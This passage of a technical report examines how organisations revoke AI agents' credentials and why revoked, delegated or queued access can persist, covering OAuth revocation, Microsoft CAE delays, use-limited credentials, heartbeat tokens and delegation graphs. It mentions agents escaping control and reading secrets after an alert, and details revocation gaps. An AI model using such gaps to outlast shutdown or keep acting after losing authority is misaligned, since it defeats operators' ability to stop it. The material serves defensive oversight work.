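AWS favours automatic action. It warns that an agent can keep operating for hours before anyone responds, and it aims to isolate agents within minutes of detection. When an anomaly exceeds a set severity, software saves a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then blocks all actions by the agent's cloud account and notifies the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a safe fallback. AWS also warns against stopping an agent without revoking its credentials, because someone could restart it with the same access.

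Saving the copy before revoking the token preserves evidence but delays the revocation. If saving takes 30 seconds, an agent that makes 5 calls a second makes 150 more before it loses access. Pausing the agent or holding its risky calls first would avoid most of the risk from this delay without destroying the evidence. But neither would stop a thief who has copied the token, so a company that suspects theft may prefer to revoke the token first and accept a less complete record.

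AWS leaves the severity level to the operator and gives no error rates or test results. Severity alone is also not enough to decide whether to revoke a token, because the threshold formula uses the probability of an attack as well as the harm. A bulk export of customer records, for example, is severe whether or not it is part of an attack.

OpenAI's slow responses support automatic action. Its agents read the 956 secrets after the alert on 19 July but before staff began stopping them. People can also make bad decisions, as the advice of 27 June showed.

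In those cases the alarm was real, but a company that revokes tokens automatically will also act on false alarms, which are far more numerous and seldom reach the news. An outsider who worked out what triggers revocation could also set it off deliberately to shut down the company's agents.

AWS recommends that more than one person approve restoring an agent's access, so that nobody reactivates it too soon. The second escape at OpenAI shows the risk of a hasty restart. But waiting for a second approver makes false alarms more disruptive. If software revokes the support agent's token at 2 a.m. and the second approver starts work at 8, customers wait six hours. That delay raises *C*, so the company should require a higher probability before it revokes automatically.

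A company can reduce the conflict by first taking an action that is easy to undo and asking questions afterwards. Software could hold the support agent's outgoing email as soon as the alarm goes off, while an analyst asks whoever assigned the task. The manager could confirm within a minute that she had requested the defect notice, which a detector could not determine from the log. If nobody answers within a set time, the software could pause the agent or revoke its token. Some evidence, such as calls in the database's log that are missing from the agent's complete log, is strong enough to skip the question, because waiting for the manager would only give a thief more time.

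## Why can a revoked token keep working, and for how many calls?

A request to revoke a token goes to the authorization server, but the agent's calls go to resource servers. Unless something notifies a resource server of the revocation, it may keep accepting the token until the token expires.

Suppose the support agent receives an access token for the customer database at 10:00, valid for one hour, and the company revokes it at 10:11. If the revocation never reaches the database, the token works for another 49 minutes. At 5 calls a second, the agent can make 14,700 calls in that time.

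### From the order to the refused call

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013; RFC 7009) sets out the standard procedure for revoking a token. A program sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address. The server checks the program's credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that program, and cancels the token. The table follows the support agent's token through this procedure.

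| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The authorization server signs an access token that expires at 11:00 |
| 10:11:00 | The agent's software asks the authorization server to revoke it |
| 10:11:01 | The authorization server records the revocation and replies with code 200, meaning success |
| 10:11:02 | The agent presents the token to the database, which accepts it |
| 11:00:00 | The database refuses the token because it has expired |

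The database accepts the call at 10:11:02 because it checks the self-contained token using only the authorization server's public key, which it already has. The signature is genuine, the expiry time is in the future and the permissions match the call. The authorization server wrote all of this at 10:00, so the token can't reflect anything that happened at 10:11.

If the token were only an identifier, the database would detect the revocation through introspection at the next call. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the choice between the two kinds of token to the system's designer. For self-contained tokens, they suggest either short lifetimes or an extra channel between the two servers, which had no standard at the time.

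A reply of 200 is therefore weak evidence that the agent has lost access. The authorization server also sends 200 when the token was already invalid, and if the server runs on several machines, the revocation may reach them at different times. Some servers send 200 without revoking anything. AuthHero, an open-source authorization server, replies with 200 to a request to revoke an access token without looking the token up, because it keeps no record of access tokens. RFC 7009 requires servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. It also defines an error code for servers that cannot revoke access tokens, which would give a responder a clearer warning.

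Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the procedure for users who log out or uninstall an application, not as a general defence against stolen tokens. Only the program that received a token can request its revocation, so a security team usually has to use an administrator's console instead.

That console may not solve the problem either. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* examines Entra ID, which many companies use to manage access to Microsoft's products. Entra ID issues self-contained tokens and supports neither RFC 7009 nor introspection. If an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an ordinary access token can still work for up to 90 minutes. Microsoft has a separate system that pushes events to shorten this delay, but it covers only some tokens.

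### Refresh tokens and global revocation

Revoking only the access token can achieve little, because the agent's software may use its refresh token to get a new one within a second. Under RFC 7009, the authorization server may cancel the refresh token along with the access token, but it doesn't have to. Under the same RFC, a server that cancels a refresh token should also cancel all access tokens based on the same authorization, if it can revoke access tokens.

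Responders should therefore start with the refresh token, then deal with the remaining access tokens. They also have to stop the agent from logging in again. An agent that holds an application secret needs no refresh token, as in the ARTEX attacks.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool to have all of a user's refresh tokens revoked at once. The tool identifies the user, for example by email address, and the authorization server must cancel the tokens and require a new login before it issues any more. This would suit a company whose alarm comes from a detector outside the authorization server, a case RFC 7009 does not provide for.

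The proposal has the same weakness with access tokens. Revoking them remains optional because it may be too hard for some servers, so a server can report success without revoking any. Parecki states that the success code, 204, means only that revocation has begun. A server may send a second message when it has finished, but this is also optional.

If the support agent works under Dana's authority, an order to revoke all of Dana's tokens would also log Dana out. Anyone who gained control of the security tool could log out the whole company. The proposal is far from being a standard. Parecki submitted it as an individual, the IETF has not endorsed it, and the latest version expired in August 2026.

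### Ways to shorten the delay

The main remedies differ in how the resource server, or something in front of it, finds out that the token is no longer good.

| Remedy | Longest delay | Running cost | If a component fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short TTL | What remains of the token's life | One renewal per TTL | Agents stop as their tokens expire |
| Introspection at every call | Almost none | One extra request per call | The resource server must refuse every call or accept unchecked tokens |
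| Introspection with a cache | The cache's TTL | One extra request per cache period | Cached answers work until they expire |
| Pushed event | Delivery and processing time | One message per revocation to each server | A lost message leaves the token valid until it expires |
| Refusal at a gateway | Time to update the gateway | Every call makes an extra stop | All calls stop, or some go around it |

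A **short TTL** is the simplest remedy because the resource server needs no new software. If revocations happen at random times, a revoked token keeps working for half the TTL on average. Cutting the TTL from an hour to five minutes would reduce that average from 30 minutes to two and a half, but an agent that runs continuously would renew its token 288 times a day instead of 24. Microsoft tried short lifetimes and found that they made its applications less reliable without removing the risk. However, those applications were office software used by people, and an agent can renew a token in the middle of a task without being disrupted as long as the authorization server responds.

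**Introspection** moves the decision back to the authorization server. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the server reports whether a token is "active". The standard lets the server define that term, but it usually means the token has not expired or been revoked.

At 5 calls a second, the support agent would generate 432,000 of these requests a day. According to ERNW, Microsoft doesn't offer introspection in Entra ID because of this load. If the database caches each answer for 60 seconds, it makes at most 1,440 requests a day for this token, but the agent could make up to 300 calls after a revocation. A company could use cached answers for reading records and make a fresh request before every export or payment.

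When the authorization server is unreachable, the resource server must either refuse every call or accept tokens it can't check. Refusing every call would stop the company's agents. Accepting unchecked tokens would keep them working, but an attacker who could overload the authorization server could then use a revoked token.

**Pushed events** remove the need to ask about tokens that nobody has revoked. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security messages between organisations, and *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a set of messages for it, known as CAEP. The most relevant message, "session revoked", can name a single session or every session that matches a combination of user, device and customer account, so a company could end the support agent's session without logging Dana out.

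Each message can include the time of the revocation and the time the sender created the message. In one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples, these are 168 seconds apart. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how long the delay typically is, but a receiver could use the two fields to measure part of the real delay. The message then has to arrive and the resource server has to act on it, and either step can fail.

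If a pushed revocation event is lost, the resource server still treats the token as valid and has no sign that anything is wrong. A moderately short TTL is a useful backstop. Parecki mentions that resource servers could also download a list of revoked tokens at intervals, but an earlier proposal for such a list expired without becoming a standard.

**A gateway** can refuse the agent by name, whichever token it presents. One rule would stop the support agent's calls to all four of its systems, even if four different authorization servers issued the tokens. The rule takes effect within seconds if all the gateway's machines receive it quickly. It doesn't stop a thief from calling the database directly unless the database accepts calls only from the gateway.

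### API keys and temporary cloud credentials

An API key often has no expiry date, so a short TTL cannot limit the damage. But a service normally looks up the key in its own records, so deleting it there can take effect at the next call unless the service caches the result. Deleting the key would also stop anyone else who uses it, and finding out who they are is usually the slowest step.

API keys also bypass controls that apply only to tokens. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* warns that Conditional Access policies do not apply when an agent uses an API key, because the agent never asks Entra ID for a token. A company could disable the agent in Entra ID and still leave the key working. If the gateway holds the key and the agent never sees it, the company can cut off the agent without replacing the key.

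Cloud platforms also issue temporary credentials that expire after minutes or hours. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator cannot cancel a single credential but can add a rule that blocks every credential issued to the same role before a given time. Amazon checks its rules at each request, so the block can take effect long before the credentials expire, although the rule takes some time to spread. It also interrupts every other program that uses the role. If the attacker still controls the machine that obtained the credentials, they can fetch new ones.

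### How quickly Microsoft's events take effect

Under Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE), Entra ID notifies services such as Exchange email when an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its refresh tokens. The service then refuses the user's token even though it has not expired. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that the delay can reach 15 minutes. Restrictions on network location take effect immediately, because the service can check the caller's IP address itself.

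ERNW, a German security company, measured the delays in tests it published in September 2026. Its testers triggered each event three times for four services and tried the token every 10 seconds until the service rejected it. SharePoint, which stores documents, and Teams, a chat service, usually rejected it within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Microsoft Graph, which provides access to many of Microsoft's services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event.

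The table converts these delays into calls by an agent that makes 5 a second.

| Case | Time the token keeps working | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams, most tests | 10–40 seconds | 50–200 |
| Exchange, slow tests | About 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| Microsoft's stated delay | Up to 15 minutes | 4,500 |
| Ordinary token without CAE | Up to 90 minutes | 27,000 |
| Long-lived CAE token when no event fires | Up to 28 hours | 504,000 |

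Three tests per case are too few to establish a maximum, so an operator should plan for Microsoft's 15 minutes. The measurements still show how much the delay depends on the service. If the company revoked the support agent's access to Exchange and SharePoint at the same moment, the agent might lose its documents in 20 seconds, but four minutes later it might still be able to email out anything it had already read.

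The last row of the table comes from a side effect of CAE. Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours because it expects events, rather than expiry, to end access. A thief who triggers no event can then use a stolen token for a day instead of an hour. ERNW found such long lifetimes at only 7 of the 33 services that supported CAE. It recommends setting a sign-in frequency, which brings the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes. According to Microsoft, however, that control doesn't apply to agents with their own identities.

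### Which tokens the events cover

ERNW obtained tokens for 780 of Microsoft's own services and could read 740 of the tokens. Only 33 of those, or 4.5%, were marked as Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) tokens. The services without CAE tokens included Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, and Azure Storage. Each service counts equally in that percentage, and CAE covers some of the most heavily used ones, so its share of actual calls is probably much higher. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) accepts ERNW's evidence without repeating the tests and concludes that CAE is much less widespread than many administrators probably assume.

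Even a service that supports CAE may receive ordinary tokens, because the program requesting a token can ask for either kind. ERNW found Microsoft's own programs requesting ordinary tokens for services that support CAE. A thief with a refresh token that isn't tied to a particular device can deliberately request an ordinary access token, which CAE events cannot revoke.

For AI agents, coverage depends on which identity the token represents. An agent in Entra ID can act on behalf of an employee, under its own identity, or through a user account that an administrator created for it.

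When the support agent acts for Dana, the token is in Dana's name and the events for human users apply. The company can cut the agent off by disabling Dana's account or revoking her refresh tokens, but Dana loses her access too.

When an agent acts under its own identity, the closest match is CAE for workload identities (identities that belong to software). According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to calls to Microsoft Graph. It covers applications that a company has built for itself, and it responds when someone disables or deletes the identity or when Microsoft rates it as high risk. It excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles automatically, and developers have to opt in. The document does not mention agent identities, so an operator should test whether CAE covers them before relying on it.

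Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* leaves a similar gap. Disabling an agent prevents it from receiving new tokens, but Microsoft does not explain what happens to tokens the agent already has. A careful operator would assume those tokens work until they expire.

Disabling only the agent that set off the alarm may also not be enough. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found that an agent identity has no secret of its own. Its "blueprint", a template that several agents can share, holds the secret and exchanges it for a token for one particular agent. Someone who stole that secret could presumably request tokens for the other agents that share the blueprint.

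A company can also manually flag an application as compromised. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that does this and triggers revocation through CAE, as long as the application's tokens carry the mark. An application that still has its secret could then log in again, so the company also needs a policy that blocks it. Microsoft offers such policies for applications the company registered itself, but not for other vendors' cloud products, such as Drift.

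Other actions that look like revocation may have no effect on existing tokens. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a 2024 test with Graph Explorer, a tool for trying out Microsoft Graph. After deleting the tool's identity, the tester could still send requests with its token. Blocking the user eventually ended access.

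The largest gap for agents may be their tools. ERNW found no public way for other companies to connect their own resource servers to CAE. If the software company builds an MCP server for its ticket system and protects it with Entra ID, that server cannot subscribe to CAE events. Unless the company puts a separate Microsoft network product in front of the server, it has to use short-lived tokens or refuse the agent's calls at a gateway.

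In August 2026, Microsoft began extending CAE to Dataverse, a business database, according to Microsoft's *Power Platform* (2026). But that change covers people who sign in interactively, which an autonomous agent does not do.

### Parakhin's four strategies

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) expresses revocation delay as a number of calls and proposes a credential that limits this number directly. Parakhin works at Okta, which sells identity products and could benefit if companies issued and renewed credentials more often.

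Parakhin borrows his approach from processor design. Each processor core keeps its own copy of the data it is using, and when one core changes the data, the other copies are out of date. Similarly, a token is a copy of a permission that may have changed since the authorization server issued the token. Processor designers have several ways to deal with stale copies, and Parakhin matches four of them to ways of revoking a credential.

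He tested them in a simulation of a sales agent that makes 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time. The authorization server revokes the agent's credential at the start. In the table, *v* is the number of calls per tick.

| Strategy | Upper limit on calls after revocation | Settings | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after a TTL | *v* × TTL | TTL of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
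| Periodic check | *v* × (network delay + check interval) | 1 tick and 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Pushed invalidation | *v* × network delay | 5 ticks | 500 |
| Use limit | *n* | *n* = 50 uses | 50 |

The periodic check is similar to introspection with a cache. Its result assumes a network delay of 1 tick, compared with 5 for pushed invalidation. If both had a delay of 5 ticks, the formula would give 2,800 calls for the periodic check.

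With a use limit, each credential works for *n* calls, after which the agent must request another from the authorization server. If the company has revoked the agent's access, the server refuses the request. Suppose the support agent has a credential for 50 calls and has made 30 when the company revokes its access. It can make only 20 more, whether that takes four seconds at 5 calls a second or a fifth of a second at 100.

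The other three limits all contain *v* because they end access after a set time, and a faster agent fits more calls into that time, whereas a use limit ends access after a set number of uses. Parakhin concludes that an agent making more than about 10 calls a second should not have a credential limited only by time.

### What the use limit costs

Parakhin presents the drop from 6,000 calls to 50, a factor of 120, as his central result, but it also requires 120 times as many renewals. At 100 calls per tick, an agent has to renew a 50-use credential twice per tick, compared with once every 60 ticks for a credential with a 60-tick TTL. If the agent's call rate is steady and known, a use limit has the same effect as a very short TTL. In this case, a TTL of half a tick would also allow at most 50 calls and require the same number of renewals.

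A use limit becomes more useful when the call rate is unpredictable. Suppose the company gives the support agent a 10-second TTL, expecting 5 calls a second and therefore at most 50 calls after a revocation. If a thief uses the token at the 83 calls a second that Kolhe claims for agents, the maximum rises to 830, whereas a 50-use credential would still allow at most 50.

A use limit works less well with a slow agent. An agent that makes one call an hour would take more than two days to use up 50 calls, and a thief could keep an unused credential for months. The solution is to combine the two limits, so that the credential expires after 50 calls or five minutes, whichever comes first. The number of calls after revocation then cannot exceed the smaller of *n* and *v* × TTL.

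Parakhin's other two scenarios show how much the ranking depends on the settings. In one, payment agents each make about one call every two ticks. In the other, agents suddenly speed up to 12 calls per tick, and the system revokes their access automatically.

| Strategy | Payment agents | Sudden burst |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after a TTL | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Periodic check | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Pushed invalidation | 14.9 | 108.0 |
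| Use limit | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The numbers are averages of ten runs. Pushed invalidation was best for the payment agents, which call so slowly that the use limit of 60 was high for them. Their TTL result understates how many calls a TTL can allow, because only 20 of its 120 ticks remained at revocation. A revocation just after a renewal would have allowed about six times as many calls.

In the burst scenario, the periodic check did best. The TTL was 3,000 ticks, but the simulation lasted only 300, so no credential expired. Parakhin reports that the use limit reduced the number of calls by a factor of 184, but a longer simulation would have made that factor larger.

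### Does the result hold outside the simulation?

The simulation of the sales agent confirms the formulas because it is built from them. If an agent makes 100 calls per tick and its credential lasts 60 ticks, it will make 6,000 calls. Parakhin got exactly the predicted number in all ten runs and takes this as proof that the limits are exact. The match shows that the program does what he intended, but the simulation includes no measurements from a real authorization server, network or gateway. In a real system, a credential may last an hour and a pushed event may take 20 seconds or 15 minutes to arrive, so the ratios between the strategies could be very different.

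The comparison with processors does not add much evidence either. Parakhin checked by hand that the state changes in a processor's memory have counterparts in his system, but he acknowledges that processors have no counterpart to expiry and use limits. The argument for the use limit rests only on counting, so it does not depend on the comparison.

Counting is also the hard part in practice. In Parakhin's simulator, the agent keeps the count and requests a new credential when it reaches zero. A thief who has copied the credential would do neither, so the count has to be kept where the caller cannot change it, such as on the resource server or a gateway.

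If a database runs on four machines and each keeps its own count, someone could use a 50-call credential 200 times. The machines could share one counter, but then every call would need the kind of extra request that self-contained tokens were meant to avoid. A gateway that handles every call could keep the count more easily, but it could also check each call against a list of revoked agents, which would usually stop the agent sooner than a 50-call limit would.

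The use limit still has an advantage if the gateway loses contact with the authorization server. A revocation order would not reach the gateway, but the credential would run out anyway. However, harmless agents would also stop once they had used up their calls.

The limit also applies to each credential separately. The support agent has four, one for each system, so it could make up to 200 calls after a revocation. An agent that can pass its authority to other agents could multiply the number further. Parakhin tested at most ten agents, and he leaves larger systems and failures of the authorization server to later work.

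The most serious objection is that some calls do more harm than others, as Parakhin acknowledges. An attacker who knows only 50 calls are left can choose the 50 most harmful. If each one exports 4,000 customer records, the attacker gets 200,000. The support agent's leak requires only one export and one email.

The company could set the limit according to what the call does. A credential for reading tickets might allow 50 uses, while one for exports or outside email allows only one. Renewals are more frequent when the limit is lower. With a limit of *n* uses, 1/*n* of calls need a renewal, which is 2% for a limit of 50, 10% for 10, and 100% for one. With a limit of one, the agent contacts the authorization server before every export, which adds about as much overhead as introspection at every call and gives about the same protection.

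## What happens to delegated credentials and queued work?

Work the agent had already started could continue even if every resource server immediately refused a revoked token. Suppose the support agent does three more things before the company revokes its tokens at 10:11.

| Time | Action | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Gives the translation agent a narrower token for one folder in the document store | Until 11:02 |
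| 10:04 | Queues an email to an outside address | 10:30 |
| 10:06 | Schedules an export of customer records to an outside server | Every midnight |

After 10:11, all of this could happen without the support agent's own tokens. At 5 calls a second, the translation agent could make 15,300 calls before its token expires. The export could run every night until someone finds it.

### What survives each way of stopping the agent

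The company could revoke the support agent's tokens, end its running process, or cancel its task. The table shows the likely result of each if the other systems make no extra checks.

| Left behind | Revoke the tokens | End the process | Cancel the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation agent's token | Works until 11:02 | Works until 11:02 | Works until 11:02 |
| Queued email | Goes out if the email service checked permission only on arrival | Goes out | Goes out unless the service removes it from the queue |
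| Nightly export | Runs under the database's own account | Runs | Runs, because the call that scheduled it has finished |

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that each of these actions can succeed and still leave work running. Revoking a token ends only that token, but the agent may have already used it to obtain another or to start a job that never checks it again. Services that work in two steps can have a similar problem. For example, a payment service might check the token when it reserves the money but not when it pays, so revoking the token between those steps would not stop the payment.

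Cancelling a job does not guarantee that it will stop. When an agent's software cancels a job under MCP's Tasks extension, the job's status changes only eventually, and the work may finish first. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, likewise guarantees only an attempt to cancel.

Zhu and Wang consider these limits reasonable because a remote service cannot take back work that has passed a point of no return. A service can easily discard a task that an agent has only proposed. But once the service has accepted the task, it may already have queued a message, and a running task may have passed credentials to other agents.

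One remedy is to check again when an action takes effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proposes a gate outside the agent's software that blocks any effect of a cancelled run, such as an email or payment, even though a tool may keep computing. The gate can block only effects that pass through it, so it would stop the queued email only if the email service checked with the gate again at 10:30.

### Why tokens narrowed offline are hard to recall

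The support agent could have obtained the translation agent's token by sending its own token to the authorization server and asking for a narrower one in exchange. The server would then have a record of both tokens and could revoke them together, although each exchange takes extra time.

The other way is to narrow the token offline. Formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the support agent add its own restrictions, such as one folder and an 11:02 expiry, and pass the result to the translation agent. The document store can verify the restrictions, but the authorization server has no record of the narrower token, so it has no identifier to put on a revocation list. The translation agent could narrow the token again and give it to a third agent.

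South calls revocation in such delegation chains "largely unsolved". If Dana withdraws the support agent's access, there is no clear, immediate way to pass that decision down a chain of offline tokens. Security messages from the Shared Signals Framework could help, but only at services that receive them and can link the narrower token to the original.

The document store could make that connection by checking every grant in the chain. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a holiday booking. A user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator lets a flight agent reserve tickets for up to $1,500. If the user revokes the coordinator's authority, a booking service that traces the flight agent's token back through the coordinator will refuse the token.

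This check requires a network request, which removes the main advantage of offline tokens. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is usually worth it, because revoking a token that services check purely offline is "extremely hard or even impossible". *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), a design for systems spanning several organisations, relies on expiry dates and leaves immediate revocation to future work.

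Another option is to give the translation agent no token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request and carries out the operation. The translation agent would then have no credentials to keep or pass on.

South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing the agent. Removal includes deleting the agent from every system's permission lists and transferring or shutting down whatever it owns. The nightly export would count as something it owns, provided the database recorded which agent created the job.

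### Credentials that need a heartbeat

In 2026, Saurabh Deochake proposed tying an agent's credential to its parent's heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) write that under this scheme the parent periodically proves that it is alive, and the child can outlast the parent only for a limited "zombie window".

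Suppose each confirmation is valid for 30 seconds and the support agent sends one every 10 seconds. If the company ends the support agent's process at 10:11, the translation agent loses access within 30 seconds, after at most 150 calls instead of 15,300. The document store doesn't need a list of revoked tokens because it rejects any token without a recent confirmation.

Ending the parent's process now also ends the child's access, but revoking the parent's access token may not. If a misled support agent is still running and can sign its own confirmations, it can maintain the translation agent's access. A thief who has copied the signing key can do the same. The company therefore has to withdraw the parent's ability to confirm as well as its access to data. The document store's clock also has to be roughly right, or the store will accept old confirmations.

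In a longer chain, the windows can add up. The translation agent could confirm a third agent just before losing its own access, which would give the third agent up to another 30 seconds. A fourth agent could keep its access for 90 seconds in total. If each confirmation expired no later than the one above it, the whole chain would stay within 30 seconds.

Each child would need 8,640 confirmations a day. Harmless agents would stop if the network failed for half a minute or if their parent finished its part of the task early. The basic idea predates AI agents. *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) describes a suggestion from SPKI, an earlier certificate system, to avoid unreliable revocation by periodically refreshing short-lived certificates.

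Heartbeats do not stop the email or the export unless the systems that carry them out also require a recent confirmation before acting. A heartbeat for the nightly job would have to continue until midnight, long after the support agent had finished with ticket 813.

Zhu and Wang's paper on agent populations takes a different approach to agents that are offline when an ancestor loses its authority. The service that carries out an action checks the agent's whole line of descent each time, so a grandchild that returns a week later fails its first check. The same check covers an agent restored from a backup. The restored copy gets a new identity and has to obtain new authority, even if its code is unchanged.

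### Revoking one delegation without its neighbours

Heartbeats track a single parent agent, but several agents may delegate to the same specialist. Suppose the support and reporting agents both use a translation agent. If the company withdraws the support agent's delegation, the translation agent should still be able to work for the reporting agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose access in such a case. They represent delegations as arrows in a graph *G* that starts from one or more trusted sources, called roots. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. When the company withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that lose authority are

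reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

Here, reach(*G*) is the set of agents reachable from a root. The formula therefore gives the agents that were reachable only through *e*. The table compares it with two simpler methods. One revokes the translation agent and everything below it. The other does the same but stops at the edge of the company's own systems.

| Delegation withdrawn | Should lose access | Full cascade revokes | Company-only cascade revokes |
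|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent's | Nobody | Translation and glossary agents | Translation agent |
| Support and reporting agents' | Translation and glossary agents | Translation and glossary agents | Translation agent |

Both cascades revoke too much in the first row. In the second row, the company-only cascade revokes too little because the vendor's glossary agent keeps its access.

In the second row, each delegation has a backup when considered alone, so software that checks the two withdrawals separately and combines the answers will wrongly revoke nobody. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs, and in about 21% of them it missed at least one agent that should have lost access. Responders often withdraw several delegations at once during an incident, so the software has to remove them all from the graph before calculating who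 has lost access.

Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. They then replayed 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent had another source of authority. They report that in every replay, VERA preserved the agent and the full cascade revoked it.

That contrast follows from the definitions, so the 320 replays mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The frequency of agents with several parents is more informative, but the researchers designed those workflows themselves. They also examined the code of 28 outside applications and found steps with more than one parent in 31 of 47 graphs. These graphs show which step can follow which and may not match the delegations in a running system.

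Calculating who loses access took about 2 milliseconds in a graph of 2,000 agents, and verifying the signed evidence took almost half a second. A service does this work when a revocation arrives, not at every call. Liu and colleagues leave delivery to a system outside VERA, so a service will keep accepting the old delegation until the revocation arrives.

VERA's rule assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If a payment needs approval from both a manager and the finance team, losing either approval should stop it, so this case requires a different formula. VERA also doesn't specify what happens to a job that the translation agent has already accepted from the support agent.

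### Closing an authority at its root

Zhu and Wang's paper on revocation addresses that leftover work. In their counterexample, a remote worker serves two authorities, A and B. Under A, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The company then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has ended. All three actions succeed, but the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

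Shutting down the worker would prevent the purchase but also interrupt B's legitimate work. Leaving the worker running because B still authorises it would let A's leftover job run under B's authority. Zhu and Wang therefore want to close every path that depends on A while keeping work that B can justify independently. They call this root-scoped quiescence, meaning that a withdrawn authority can no longer cause any new effect, although other work may continue.

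The protocol first records the end of A's current grant in a ledger. From then on, nobody can use that grant to issue or expand authority. Existing tokens still work and queued jobs can still run, so each provider must also install a barrier, a check that refuses any later effect based on the old grant. The provider must run this check when it sends the email or makes the payment, because a check when the request arrives would miss work already in the queue.

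Each provider then accounts for everything created under the old grant. A job may have ended, expired, been blocked by the barrier, or taken effect before the barrier was in place. In the last case, the provider issues a signed receipt. The receipt doesn't undo the effect, so recalling a shipment or refunding a payment would be a separate task.

Messages between providers must be tracked separately. Suppose the document store passes a file to the email service, then checks its queue and reports that it has nothing left to send. The email service checked its inbox just before the file arrived, so it reports that the inbox is empty. Both reports are true, but the file is still in transit. The protocol therefore gives each transfer a unique identifier and requires a matching record of its acceptance, refusal or expiry. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one missing message and one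 duplicate could cancel out.

When an authority behind a job ends, a shared worker may keep the job only if another current authority is sufficient by itself. Suppose authority A ends. If either A or B could authorise the job, the worker can switch it to B in one recorded step without changing or enlarging the operation. If the job needs both, it has to stop.

The final verdict is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". The table applies the protocol to the support agent, assuming that the email service has a suitable barrier and the database does not.

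| Leftover | Evidence after revocation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translation agent's token | The document store refuses everything based on the old grant | Closed |
| Email queued for 10:30 | The email service confirms that it has refused the message | Closed |
| Scheduled exports | The database can neither list its jobs nor block them | Unknown |

The overall verdict stays "indeterminate" however long the company waits. If the database confirmed that the midnight job was still active, the verdict would be "not quiescent". This is more useful than a success code because it directs responders to the database.

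Zhu and Wang also prove that a cleverer observer could not avoid the uncertainty. Two databases can look identical from outside when only one has a hidden export job. If neither offers a complete list or a barrier, the observer must judge them the same way, and will either wrongly declare the one with the job safe or never be able to confirm that the other is.

### Seventeen tests without an outside provider

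Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on 17 cases, and all gave the expected outcome. In the most informative cases, a worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation, and then presented the effect.

| Action taken | Cases | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancel the task and end the grant at its root | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancel the task, end the grant and install a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

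The effect and its timing were the same throughout, which supports the claim that the barrier caused the difference in outcome. In two further cases, the barrier remained in place after a restart and stopped a process that was working from outdated information. In others, the software correctly withheld a "quiescent" verdict when a job was open or evidence was missing.

Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program to check the records of all 17 cases. It agreed with every outcome and rejected 44 records that they had altered while keeping the digital fingerprints consistent. The second program gives some protection against a bug in the first, but Zhu and Wang chose the cases, defined the correct answers and wrote both programs. If they misunderstood an outside provider, it could behave in a way that neither program covers.

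The tests did not contact any such provider. The "effects" were harmless records in a local file, and names such as MCP and A2A were only labels for kinds of service. The score of 17 out of 17 shows that the prototype follows its design in these cases, but it is not evidence that a real email service can install the barrier in time or that a company can find all of its agents' scheduled jobs.

### What the proposals need from outside providers

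All three proposals depend on services that the company may not control.

| Proposal | What each outside provider must do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat credentials | Refuse tokens without a recent confirmation | Accepted jobs continue without another check |
| VERA | Sign and record delegations honestly, and act on revocations | A late revocation leaves old authority in place |
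| Root-scoped quiescence | Install a barrier, account for all leftover work and issue signed receipts | One provider without these features leaves the verdict indeterminate |

The third proposal covers the most but is also the most demanding, because it needs a complete list of the services and channels that the agent's work could reach. If the support agent found an unlisted way to send email, the company could receive a "quiescent" verdict while messages still went out. A provider that stayed offline could keep the verdict at "indeterminate" forever, even if that provider had no work left.

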